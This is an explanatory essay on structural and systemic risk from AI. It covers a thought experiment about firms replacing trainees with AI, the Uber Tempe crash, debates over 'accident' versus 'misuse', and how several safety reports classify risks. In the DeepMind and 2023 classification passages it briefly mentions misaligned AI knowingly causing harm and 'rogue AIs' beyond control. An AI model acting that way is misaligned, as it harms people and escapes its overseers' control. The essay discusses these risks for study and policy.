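# Structural and Systemic Risk from AI: Concepts, Theories and Criticisms

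## What it means for a harm to have no culprit

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) arises from how AI changes the conditions under which people and organisations make choices, or from how those conditions shape decisions about AI. These conditions are incentives, laws, power relations and dependencies. Systemic risk, an older, related term, is the risk that a whole system breaks down rather than one of its parts. Writers on AI use both terms for harm that nobody planned and no faulty machine caused.

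The idea of structural risk entered AI policy through *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), a short article by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They observed that most discussion dealt either with people who misuse AI or with systems that behave in unintended ways, and so considered only the last step before the harm. They compared this to explaining an avalanche by what triggered it, when it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep. The slope stands for what social scientists call structure, which is everything in the situation that would put pressure on anyone in the actor's place. They contrast it with agency, which covers the actor's own motives, skill and care.

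That contrast comes from sociology. Other terms come from economics (incentive, externality, equilibrium) and from ecology (resilience, a system's capacity to absorb a shock and recover). Safety engineers studied how a system can fail even when each of its parts works.

Much of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing data, unlike narrow systems built for a single task, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Some of the debate concerns existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses the chance of a good future. The same reasoning applies to much smaller harms, which are easier to analyse.

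### Ten firms and their trainees

In an invented case, ten firms of about equal size make up a trade. Each takes on trainees, who do simple work supervised by experienced staff and after some years become experienced staff themselves. Then a general-purpose AI model comes on the market that does the trainees' work well. Each firm buys it, stops taking trainees and saves money. The model works as promised throughout. Fifteen years later, the experienced staff have retired or left the trade, no one has been trained to replace them, and no one in the trade can do the hard part of the work.

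An incentive is whatever makes one choice better than another for the person choosing. Every firm here has an incentive to stop training, because training means paying people who produce little, while rivals charge less and can hire those people away once they are competent. An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to someone who had no part in it. A firm that trains a beginner benefits every later employer of that person and receives nothing for it. If the payoffs are as they seem, the trade without trainees is also an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. The decline also contains a feedback loop, a process in which a system's output returns to it as input. With fewer experienced staff, the trade can teach fewer beginners, so it has even fewer experienced staff later.

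Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, presents an economic model close to this case. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice works beside one expert and acquires that expert's level of skill, which nobody can fully put into words. Novices would pay for a place with the best experts, but they have no savings, they cannot borrow against a skill that no lender could seize, and wages cannot fall below zero. They can offer only their labour, which entry-level automation makes less valuable. The best experts therefore cut training places without fully counting what the next generation would have earned from them.

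In Ide's model, output rises as soon as firms adopt the technology, but later growth can slow, and the total income of present and future generations, with later income discounted, can fall. This can happen even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same, because some novices end up learning from worse experts. But if automation saves experts enough supervision time, they take on more novices and good practice spreads faster.

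Researchers disagree about how far this has happened in real labour markets. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed payroll records for millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs, but employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed occupations. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers.

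Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, accepts that firms hired juniors less for their output than for the senior staff they would become, and now invest less in them. But Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, suspects that interest rates also contributed to the decline, since job postings in the affected occupations peaked in March 2022, when rates began to rise, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Harker reports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' reply that the most affected jobs are not in general the most sensitive to interest rates, and that the gap kept widening as rates came down. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with either older graduates or young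 workers without degrees.

There is some evidence that employers are hiring fewer juniors, though the cause is disputed. The loss of expertise years later is still a forecast. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) makes this forecast for software, but it relies on a plausible mechanism rather than data that isolate junior posts. Harker's nearest precedent comes from operating theatres, where the researcher Matt Beane observed surgical robots depriving trainee surgeons of the practice they needed.

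### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who hears the story of the ten firms may well conclude that no one is to blame. That can mean any of four things:

1. Nobody intended the harm.
2. Nothing malfunctioned.
3. No single actor could have prevented it.
4. No single actor made a noticeable difference to it.

No firm wanted the trade to lose its experts, so the claim about intention holds. But that doesn't rule out blame, because people can foresee harms they do not intend. A comment on the forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the categories that lawyers recognise between full intention and pure accident: a side effect the person knew would follow, a risk the person knew about, and a risk the person should have known about. A director who reads the staffing forecasts and carries on may be reckless without intending the loss.

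Whether a system has malfunctioned depends on what it was supposed to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. By that definition, the model in the ten firms has not malfunctioned. The report's glossary defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users or society as a whole. It is less clear whether the model is aligned in this sense, because it does what the firms want but society might have wanted something else.

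Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns against inferring misalignment from results. Unless someone specifies the relevant intention in advance, almost any harm can be called "unintended" afterwards. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind most current general-purpose AI, in the year 2000. The system was aligned by the standards of what people knew and wanted then. If transformers later did severe damage, it would count as misaligned under a test based on results. Under such a test, almost every harmful technology would count as having malfunctioned.

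None of the ten firms could have prevented the shortage alone. A firm that kept training people while the others did not would have borne the cost and probably lost many of them to the other nine. At best, the trade would have ended up with a tenth of the experts it needed. A government, though, might have prevented the shortage by requiring all ten firms to train. Anyone who claims that no single actor could have prevented a harm therefore has to say which actors the claim covers.

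The claim about a noticeable difference fits the ten firms badly because each firm's contribution is large. If one firm had decided differently and the other nine had not, the trade would have kept a tenth of a generation of experts, which anyone in it would notice. The claim suits harms by "many hands", such as those from the plastic bags and car journeys of millions of people, which Spiekermann (2014) has in mind in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*.

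*Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) retells the case from Derek Parfit that philosophers usually use to discuss these harms. Ten thousand men lie thirsty in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water they could pour into a cart, to be shared equally among the men. Together the pints would relieve the men's suffering, but a single pint gives each man only one more drop, and it seems no man could feel the difference.

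Some philosophers deny that people can collectively cause a harm or benefit if no individual act makes a difference. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021) argues that the idea is incoherent, or at least unmotivated, and that some of its appeal comes from treating a tiny chance of a huge effect as no chance. If a farm adds chickens only when sales rise by twenty-five, most purchases change nothing, but any one of them might be the twenty-fifth. Nefsky replies that some cases have no such threshold. When many people each give a pint of water to be shared among thirsty men in a desert, there is no threshold for a single pint to trigger, or only thresholds too vague for one extra drop per man to move anyone across.

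Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, leaves that dispute open and points to another way of making no difference. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical weapons research and knows that another chemist will take it if he refuses. George's work could matter a great deal to the research, but the research will go ahead with or without him. Venkatesh calls this pre-emption, and it explains how an actor can contribute a lot to a harm and still be unable to prevent it. We measure an actor's contribution by imagining it removed while everyone else acts as before, but whether the actor could have prevented the harm also depends on how others would respond.

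Small changes to the story of the ten firms can make each of the four claims true while the other three are false. Suppose one firm trains beginners for the whole trade and never checks its grading model, which is faulty and fails nearly all of them. Nobody intended the shortage, but something malfunctioned, the firm could have caught it, and the firm's conduct accounts for the entire loss. Suppose instead that the firm closes its school to deprive its rivals of staff, and replaces its own trainees with a model that works perfectly. Then nothing malfunctioned, but the other three claims are false.

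The claim that no single actor could have prevented a harm can also be true on its own. Suppose two large firms each train half the beginners in a trade, and no outside body can overrule them. Both close their schools to starve smaller firms of recruits. If either had kept its school open, the other would have lured away its teachers. Meanwhile, a faulty model drives good beginners out of the trade by rejecting their work. This case involves malice and a malfunction, and each closure removes half the training places, yet neither firm could have prevented the shortage by keeping its school open.

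Suppose the firms were instead ten thousand one-person workshops whose owners all want the trade to shrink so that their own fees rise. Each owner turns away one beginner and uses a home-made model that often gets the work wrong. No single workshop contributes noticeably to the harm, but the owners still intended it, their models malfunctioned, and a licensing board could have stopped it with one rule about training.

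### The single-actor test

Definitions in the AI literature rely on different ones of these claims. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that sorts risks by cause, reserves the word "systemic" for threats that "no single actor intended". *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* starts with technology that does harm even though it works as intended and nobody misuses it, as with fossil fuels and the climate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe come closer to the claim about prevention. They write that the structural perspective assumes that in many situations a change in one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same.

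The single-actor test is whether the level of risk would have stayed about the same if one actor had behaved differently. If so, the explanation lies mainly in structure. If not, that actor's motives, skill or care are worth examining first. The risk would have stayed about the same if any one of the ten firms, or any one owner among the ten thousand workshops, had behaved differently. A change in behaviour by the firm with the faulty grading model, or by the licensing board in the workshop example, would have altered it.

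*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gives a definition that sounds almost identical. It counts a harm as structural if the harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and would still have happened if one person had acted differently or if one system had been better aligned or had better safeguards. But an actor who could not have prevented a harm may still have been able to make it much smaller. Suppose that a single firm had trained six in every ten of the trade's beginners. If it had continued, the shortage would have been far milder, though still a shortage. The single-actor test points to that firm, because its choice changed the level of risk a good deal. Under the paper's definition, the harm can still count as structural, because the firm could not have prevented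 it alone.

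## Accidents, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe found two kinds of danger in most discussions of AI policy in 2019, now usually called misuse risk and accident risk. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video of a politician. An accident occurs when an AI system behaves in a way its makers or users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both kinds and wanted to add a structural perspective.

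### The argument in three premises

Their first premise concerns the last step before the harm. If analysts look only at that step, policy concentrates on it too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

The second premise of both views is that changing one person's behavior or circumstances would make the harm much less likely. On these views, preventing misuse means changing a malicious person's motives or keeping the technology out of their hands, while preventing accidents means making an engineer more patient, competent or careful.

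The third premise is that in many situations it would not. If so, reducing the risk requires changing the conditions that many agents share, often for all of them at once.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the railways of 1914. European armies planned to move by rail, on schedules so interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation, these plans helped cause and widen a war that arose largely from uncertainty and from decisions each side thought defensive. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but if the interpretation is right, they contributed to a catastrophe while working as intended and without anyone misusing them.

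The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which doesn't follow from the first. A long chain of causes can still pass through one person who could have broken it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post, explains the comparison with an avalanche. Many hikers might set off the avalanche, so a plan aimed at hikers has to stop every one of them, whereas rerouting the trails away from steep slopes works no matter who is hiking. The third premise is therefore plausible where many agents could each trigger the harm, but much less so where only one or two could.

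### How AI could change structure

AI can change the structure within which people make decisions, and the existing structure can also affect what they decide about AI.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of AI changing structure is nuclear deterrence. A state has a secure second-strike capability if it could still retaliate after a surprise nuclear attack, because the attacker could not destroy all its missiles, submarines and command systems. As long as both rivals have this capability, neither gains by striking first. AI could undermine it by collecting and processing enough data for one state to track the other's forces. In a crisis, a state that feared losing its missiles would then have a reason to launch them first, even if it wanted only to defend itself.

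The war that followed might not involve any AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely by changing what each government had reason to fear. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concede that the scenario's plausibility "remains to be seen". They mention similar mechanisms elsewhere. If AI helps attackers more than defenders in computer networks, states have more reason to break into each other's networks in advance. If AI makes large-scale production cheaper, markets may move towards monopoly.

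### How structure could change decisions about AI

Structural pressures can also contribute to AI accidents, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a fatal crash as an example. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the braking off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

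The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after that article. The report supports only part of the article's account, and it partly supports the commentators who blamed the car's vision. The car did detect Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. With each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use.

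"The brake" was two systems. Uber's own software delayed braking for one second after it detected an emergency, and then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms might otherwise have caused violent manoeuvres. The car, a converted Volvo, also had automatic emergency braking from the factory. Uber disabled it during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car had no way to prioritise conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three.

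None of the board's 19 findings mentions competitors or the chief executive. That part of the story matches a 2018 Business Insider investigation, which drew on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. In November 2017 a member of Uber's product team asked engineers to allow only one "bad experience" per ride at a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said they were doing this for safety, because sudden braking or swerving was itself dangerous if the human operator did not take over and other drivers were not paying attention. One employee pointed out that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother.

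Zwetsloot and Dafoe state the commercial motive as fact, but it is an inference from the timing, a bonus scheme that rewarded speed, and the opinions of some employees. Other employees blamed poor communication between teams.

Structure includes rules as well as competition, and the NTSB has firmer evidence about the rules. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission before testing self-driving cars with an operator on board. The federal road safety agency invited developers to submit safety reports but neither required nor evaluated them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The board listed Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors, along with Uber's poor safety culture and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk. It named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road while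 streaming a television show on a phone.

The crash does not look structural by the single-actor test, under which a structural risk would have stayed about the same if one actor had behaved differently. Either the operator or Uber could probably have saved Herzberg's life. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash. Uber could have left Volvo's automatic braking on, as it did after the crash, once it had moved its own radars to another frequency.

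Changing an actor's behaviour is a different thought experiment from replacing the actor. A more careful operator would probably have prevented the Uber crash, but a new operator hired into the same job might well have behaved like the old one. The new operator would also have worked alone at night, on a route the car had already driven many times without trouble. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. The NTSB cites research from several industries showing that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and worse at noticing failures when failures are rare. Uber's infrequent video checks had identified 18 operators who broke its phone rules in the eleven months to February 2018.

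Prosecutors charged the operator, the last person in the causal chain, with negligent homicide, but did not charge Uber. Polk (2019), the county attorney who reviewed the evidence against the company, found "no basis for criminal liability" and gave no reasons. The operator pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation (Newsday, 2023). The defence lawyer argued that once Uber had put one person alone in the car, a crash was bound to happen eventually.

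Within a country, legislatures, regulators and courts can change the incentives for every company at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observe that states have no such authority above them. They quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would build autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". A government under this pressure may field a system it knows is prone to accidents.

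### A perspective or a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure primarily as a perspective that one can take on any risk. Taking this perspective means asking how incentives make harmful actions more likely, even among competent and well-meaning people. Both accidents and misuse can have such causes. Uber's engineers, for example, may have both made a mistake and worked under bad incentives. Treating "accident" and "structural" as separate categories would force a choice between these two explanations.

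On this reading, it makes no sense to ask what share of the existential risk from AI is structural, or how to divide money between reducing structural risk and reducing the other kinds. One can still ask how much incentives matter to a particular risk, or whether changing them would reduce that risk more than another measure would.

The Uber crash shows the problem with assigning each cause a share of the harm. If either an attentive operator or working factory brakes would have prevented the crash, then each failure accounts for all of the harm, and the shares add up to 200%. The same happens whenever a harm needs several causes together, which is usually the case with incentives because someone has to act on them.

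The post does keep two narrower classes, which correspond to the two directions of influence:

- **AI risks with structural causes.** AI does the harm, and incentives help to explain why people let it. Besides the Uber crash (whose victim the post wrongly calls a passenger), the examples include researchers who publish a language model because their careers reward publication, after which others use it to produce misinformation.
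- **"Non-AI" risks partly caused by AI.** The immediate cause of harm may have nothing to do with AI, as in a nuclear war that begins because AI has made second-strike forces insecure.

Both classes overlap with accident and misuse. The misinformation example involves malice as well as career incentives. Other risks in these classes involve neither malice nor incompetence, such as the loss of privacy when AI makes surveillance more rewarding. According to a footnote in the post, someone could still define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided they say so and accept vague boundaries. Several later expert reports use such a category.

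The post's main author later doubted, in reply to a comment, that the terminology was worth having. The author wrote that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture. One could call a harm structural if it was "mostly" due to incentives, but it is unclear what "mostly" means. The author thus gives up the label but keeps the advice, since incentives are still among the things to check. The advice is hard to fault because it applies to every risk, but critics have objected to the whole concept for the same reason.

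### Whether "accident" excuses anyone

The researcher David Krueger recommends the post as a primer but also claims that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural. The post warns against this kind of claim, which makes sense only if structural risk is a category. Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; x-risk is short for existential risk) is mainly about what the words "accident" and "misuse" suggest about blame.

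Krueger expects an AI catastrophe to fall somewhere between misuse and accident. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to cause the disaster, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. Calling it an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it, but Krueger writes in the comments that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Most people are somewhat selfish, and some will accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for a large personal benefit. If the catastrophe then happens, they will have known it was possible, even though they did not want it.

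In a comment on the 2022 post, Krueger recommended the legal categories between full intention and pure accident: oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known risk) and negligence (a risk the person should have known about).

A person has oblique intent when they know their act will cause a harm they don't desire. For example, someone who blows up an aircraft to collect insurance on its cargo may not want to kill the passengers but knows they will die. Ashton (2021) explains in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* that even the most serious crimes do not always require a desire for the harm, because society needed a theory of intention that also covers side effects. On Krueger's expectations, a laboratory that releases a dangerous system after its own staff have warned of the danger is at least reckless.

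Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on technical safety, replied that the words have the opposite implications for products. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that the structure was at fault rather than any particular person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point and accepted it as a rhetorical reason to avoid "structural", but worried that people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful.

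Safety specialists do not use the word "accident" consistently. In the discussion under Krueger's post, one commenter reported that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse. Another said that in aviation it means only an unplanned and undesired loss. The NTSB published its findings on the Tempe crash as a "Highway Accident Report", but its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, attached a statement that the crash "was not an accident" because it was predictable and avoidable.

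Both sides of the dispute over the word "accident" agreed that accidents and misuse do not cover every case. Steven Byrnes, who defended the word in the same discussion, imagined two countries at war, each with a highly capable AI system that its generals have told to win. Together, the two systems kill everyone. Both did what their designers wanted, so this was not an accident by Byrnes's definition, and he would not call it misuse either. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers intended this outcome, because intentions are incomplete specifications.

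Shah worries that the word "structural" lets people off, but it need not, because structure and fault explain different things. The legal scale grades what a particular person knew and wanted, while structure concerns why that person, and perhaps anyone else in the same position, had a reason to go ahead. Krueger, commenting on the 2022 post, found it hard to believe that Uber's engineers had not realised that disabling the brake would probably make the car less safe. Their email shows that they had considered the danger and judged sudden manoeuvres to be worse. If they were sincere, they took one risk to avoid another, which is reckless only if the choice was unreasonable. That would be true whether or not they also hoped to please the chief executive.

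### Three cases under each reading

The readings differ on three cases already described: the Uber crash, the published language model that others use for misinformation, and the nuclear crisis.

| Case | Accident or misuse? | Single-actor test | Class in the 2022 post | Legal scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber crash | Accident | Not mainly structural | AI risk with structural causes | Negligence or recklessness |
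| Published model | Misuse | Structural if a similar model would have appeared anyway | AI risk with structural causes | Intent for the propagandist, recklessness or negligence for the publisher |
| Nuclear crisis | Neither | Depends on how many states could build the tracking system | "Non-AI" risk partly caused by AI | Intent for the government that strikes, unclear for the one that built the system |

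As a perspective on any risk, structure has no column, because it sorts nothing. It recommends looking at incentives in all three cases.

The disagreement over the Uber crash comes from the difference between changing behaviour and replacing people. The single-actor test concerns what would have happened if the operator had watched the road, while the 2022 post concerns the pressures on the company and its staff. Both accounts can be right, but they lead to different measures. Firing the operator deals with one person's conduct, while requiring two people in every test car changes the job for every operator.

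Whether the publisher could have prevented the misinformation by withholding its model depends on what other laboratories would have done. If no other laboratory was close to releasing a similar model, withholding it could have prevented the misinformation, and the publisher's judgement is the first thing to examine. Withholding it would have achieved little if five rivals were about to release equivalent models. The publisher's place on the legal scale need not differ between the two cases, because its knowledge was the same.

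The nuclear crisis is the most awkward of the three for Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who use it as their leading example of structural risk. If only one state could build a system to track its rival's submarines, that state could remove the danger by not building it. Under the single-actor test, the risk would then come from its government rather than from structure. The risk would be structural if several states could build such a system, or if companies would sell the necessary data to anyone, because one government's restraint would leave submarines almost as exposed as before.

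## How expert reports and laboratories use the third category

Several later surveys of AI risk keep misuse and accidents in some form and add a third category for harms that fit neither. Some writers call it "structural" and others "systemic", and they disagree about what belongs in it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) treated structure as a kind of cause. Some later reports mostly list effects on society in this category, such as unemployment, and put competition between developers elsewhere.

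François, Péran and colleagues (2025) describe this difference as one between hazards and harms in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, the proceedings of a meeting on open AI models. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an arms race, and a harm is the bad outcome itself, such as mass unemployment. They observe that existing taxonomies may cover a risk's domain, its causes and who is accountable for it, or its consequences.

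### Competition as a cause

A 2023 classification of catastrophic AI risks still treated competition as a separate category. It listed four sources of risk, each with a different type of cause: malicious use (intentional), AI races (environmental), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs, which nobody can control (internal). "Environmental" here refers to the pressures around the developers.

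The four causes can combine. Suppose a company in a race spends less on information security, someone leaks its model, and a criminal uses the model in an attack. The attack is misuse, but the race and the company's poor security both made it more likely. A category for races lets analysts include the race as a cause, but it also means that one attack can belong under three headings.

The Google DeepMind paper by Shah and colleagues also has four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, while in a mistake the system does not know that harm will follow. Shah and colleagues sort harms by what drives them because they want to group those that similar measures could prevent. In misuse the user is an adversary, in misalignment the AI system is, and mistakes happen because the world is complicated.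 Structural risks come from "incentives, culture, etc." The areas can overlap, and some harms may fall outside all four.

Shah and colleagues define structural risk in a way that resembles the single-actor test, and they also distinguish it from a mistake by timing. A mistake must result from a sequence of outputs short enough that the social setting stays roughly constant. In the case of the ten firms that stopped training beginners, the harm was a change in the setting itself, which took fifteen years.

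Shah and colleagues define structural risks but leave them out of the paper's scope. They call them "a much bigger category", in which each risk often needs its own approach, and consider them much harder for an AI developer to address because the remedy often requires new norms or institutions. The paper also excludes mistakes, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, should make severe harm from them unlikely. Allan Dafoe, who helped to introduce the idea of structural risk in 2019, co-wrote the paper.

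Leaving out this category is sensible for a paper about technical methods, but the paper still discusses competition in two other places. Shah and colleagues call for common standards to prevent a "race to the bottom on safety", and they think severe mistakes are more plausible in military uses, where competitive pressure could lead governments to deploy AI despite the risks. They also expect some of their technical work to help with structural risks. If developers learn to align a model with any target they choose, regulators could require models to follow rules that nobody can state precisely.

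### From causes to effects

*The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible: people in misuse, AI systems in misalignment, and complex interactions in systemic risks. Its systemic category includes concentration of power, mass unemployment, erosion of shared knowledge, permanent lock-in of today's values, and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. It puts races and failures of collective action in a separate group of "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference and unpredictability. These amplifiers make every other risk more likely and more severe.

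Treating competition as an amplifier is close to the view that structure is a perspective one can take on any risk. But it fits awkwardly with the systemic category, which is still defined by cause (no single actor intended the threat) although the risks listed in it are outcomes. If a government deliberately used AI to seize power, for example, the definition would exclude that risk, even though power would be just as concentrated as if no one had intended it.

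The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), goes further in this direction. Its three categories are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. (EU law uses the term differently.) This definition requires only that the technology is widely used, so it includes harms that don't threaten a whole system with breakdown and harms that a single actor might well be able to prevent.

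The category has two entries, labour markets and human autonomy. The previous edition (2025) also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The current edition omits these to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities.

Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on labour markets as mixed. By one estimate, AI could perform or complement tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, though this does not mean those jobs will be lost. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Effects on particular groups are easier to find. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release, while another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. The US payroll study by Brynjolfsson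 and colleagues fits this pattern. Economists still disagree about the long-run effects, partly because they disagree about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

The evidence on autonomy is newer and more limited. In one clinical study, doctors who had worked with AI-assisted diagnosis for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. In an experiment, 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Studies of AI companions, chatbots that people use for emotional contact, have mixed results, though some report more loneliness among frequent users.

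These harms may be widespread without being structural. A hospital could probably protect its doctors' skills by making them practise without the software, whatever other hospitals did. If ten thousand hospitals fail to do so, there will be ten thousand similar harms, each of which someone at the hospital concerned could have reduced.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the possibility that small losses of autonomy might accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and cause wider damage. This claim about autonomy is the closest to systemic risk in the general sense, but it is also the least certain. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and note that researchers have no empirical methods for detecting or measuring such effects.

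The report's chapter on risk management covers other structural matters. Bengio and colleagues explain that a firm that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that governments competing with other countries face a similar choice. They also describe how a fault in one widely used model could affect healthcare, finance and education at the same time. Even models from different developers may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways. A failure that spreads like this is clearly a systemic risk in the general sense, but the report treats it as a difficulty for policymakers rather than as one of its systemic risks.

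The MIT AI Risk Repository has neither a structural nor a systemic category. Slattery and colleagues compiled it from 74 existing frameworks, which together listed 1,725 risks, and they sort these risks in two ways. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, one scheme classifies risks by whether people or AI systems cause them, whether the outcome is intended, and whether they emerge in development or deployment. Arms races are hard to classify this way because people take every step in a race, but naming people as the cause does not explain why almost anyone in their position would take the same steps.

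The repository's other scheme sorts risks by subject into seven domains with 24 subdomains. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. The domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm has six subdomains: concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, the devaluation of human effort, competitive dynamics, governance failure and environmental harm. In François and colleagues' terms, competitive dynamics and governance failure are hazards, and most of the others are harms.

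| Source | How it sorts risks | What the extra category contains | Where competition appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | By what drives the harm, so as to group similar remedies | Harms from interactions that no single change would have prevented | In the structural category |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | By who or what is responsible | Mostly wide social effects | Among the "risk amplifiers" |
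| Bengio and colleagues | By malicious use, malfunction or wide deployment | Effects on labour markets and human autonomy | Among the challenges for risk management |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | By subject, and separately by entity, intent and timing | No such category | Beside unemployment |

Listing effects has practical advantages. Employment is easier to measure than an incentive, and a labour ministry can take responsibility for unemployment, while no ministry is responsible for structure. Governments can also use a list of effects while the causes are in dispute. For example, they can track a decline in the hiring of junior staff before economists agree on how much of it is due to AI and how much to interest rates.

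The disadvantage is that one entry can cover harms with different remedies. If a company gains control of a market by illegally shutting out its rivals, a competition authority could prevent that by stopping the company. But if the cost of computing power favours whichever firm is largest, restraining today's leader would only make room for the next one, so the authority would have to change the conditions for all firms. Both cases go under "concentration of power", but only the second is structural by the single-actor test.

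A list of social effects also omits structural causes that lead to other kinds of harm. The nuclear crisis that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe is neither a labour market effect nor a loss of personal autonomy, so it would not be among the systemic risks in the 2026 report. The report's chapter on systemic risks contains a good deal about jobs and chatbots but very little about competitive races.

### Asking 272 experts

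Saeri and colleagues used the repository's 24 subdomains for a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can then revise their own. They recruited 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries, and 214 completed the three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. Participants rated a risk's severity only if they claimed relevant expertise.

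For each risk, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and judged who was responsible for dealing with each risk.

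Competitive dynamics ranked second in severity under business as usual, with an average of 3.49 out of 5, and concentration of power ranked fourth with 3.47. The order means little because the top five risks all scored between 3.44 and 3.49. The average estimated probability of catastrophe was 16.6% for competition and 18.0% for concentration of power, falling to about 7% and 11% with mitigation. These figures come from fairly small groups, with 68 participants claiming expertise in competition and 80 in concentration of power.

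All participants, whatever their expertise, could also name the three risks that concerned them most. Concentration of power came second at 23.5%, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. Competition was not in the top five. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more or less salient, or that they care about things the severity scale does not capture. It is also possible that many participants saw a race as a cause of the harms they had already chosen.

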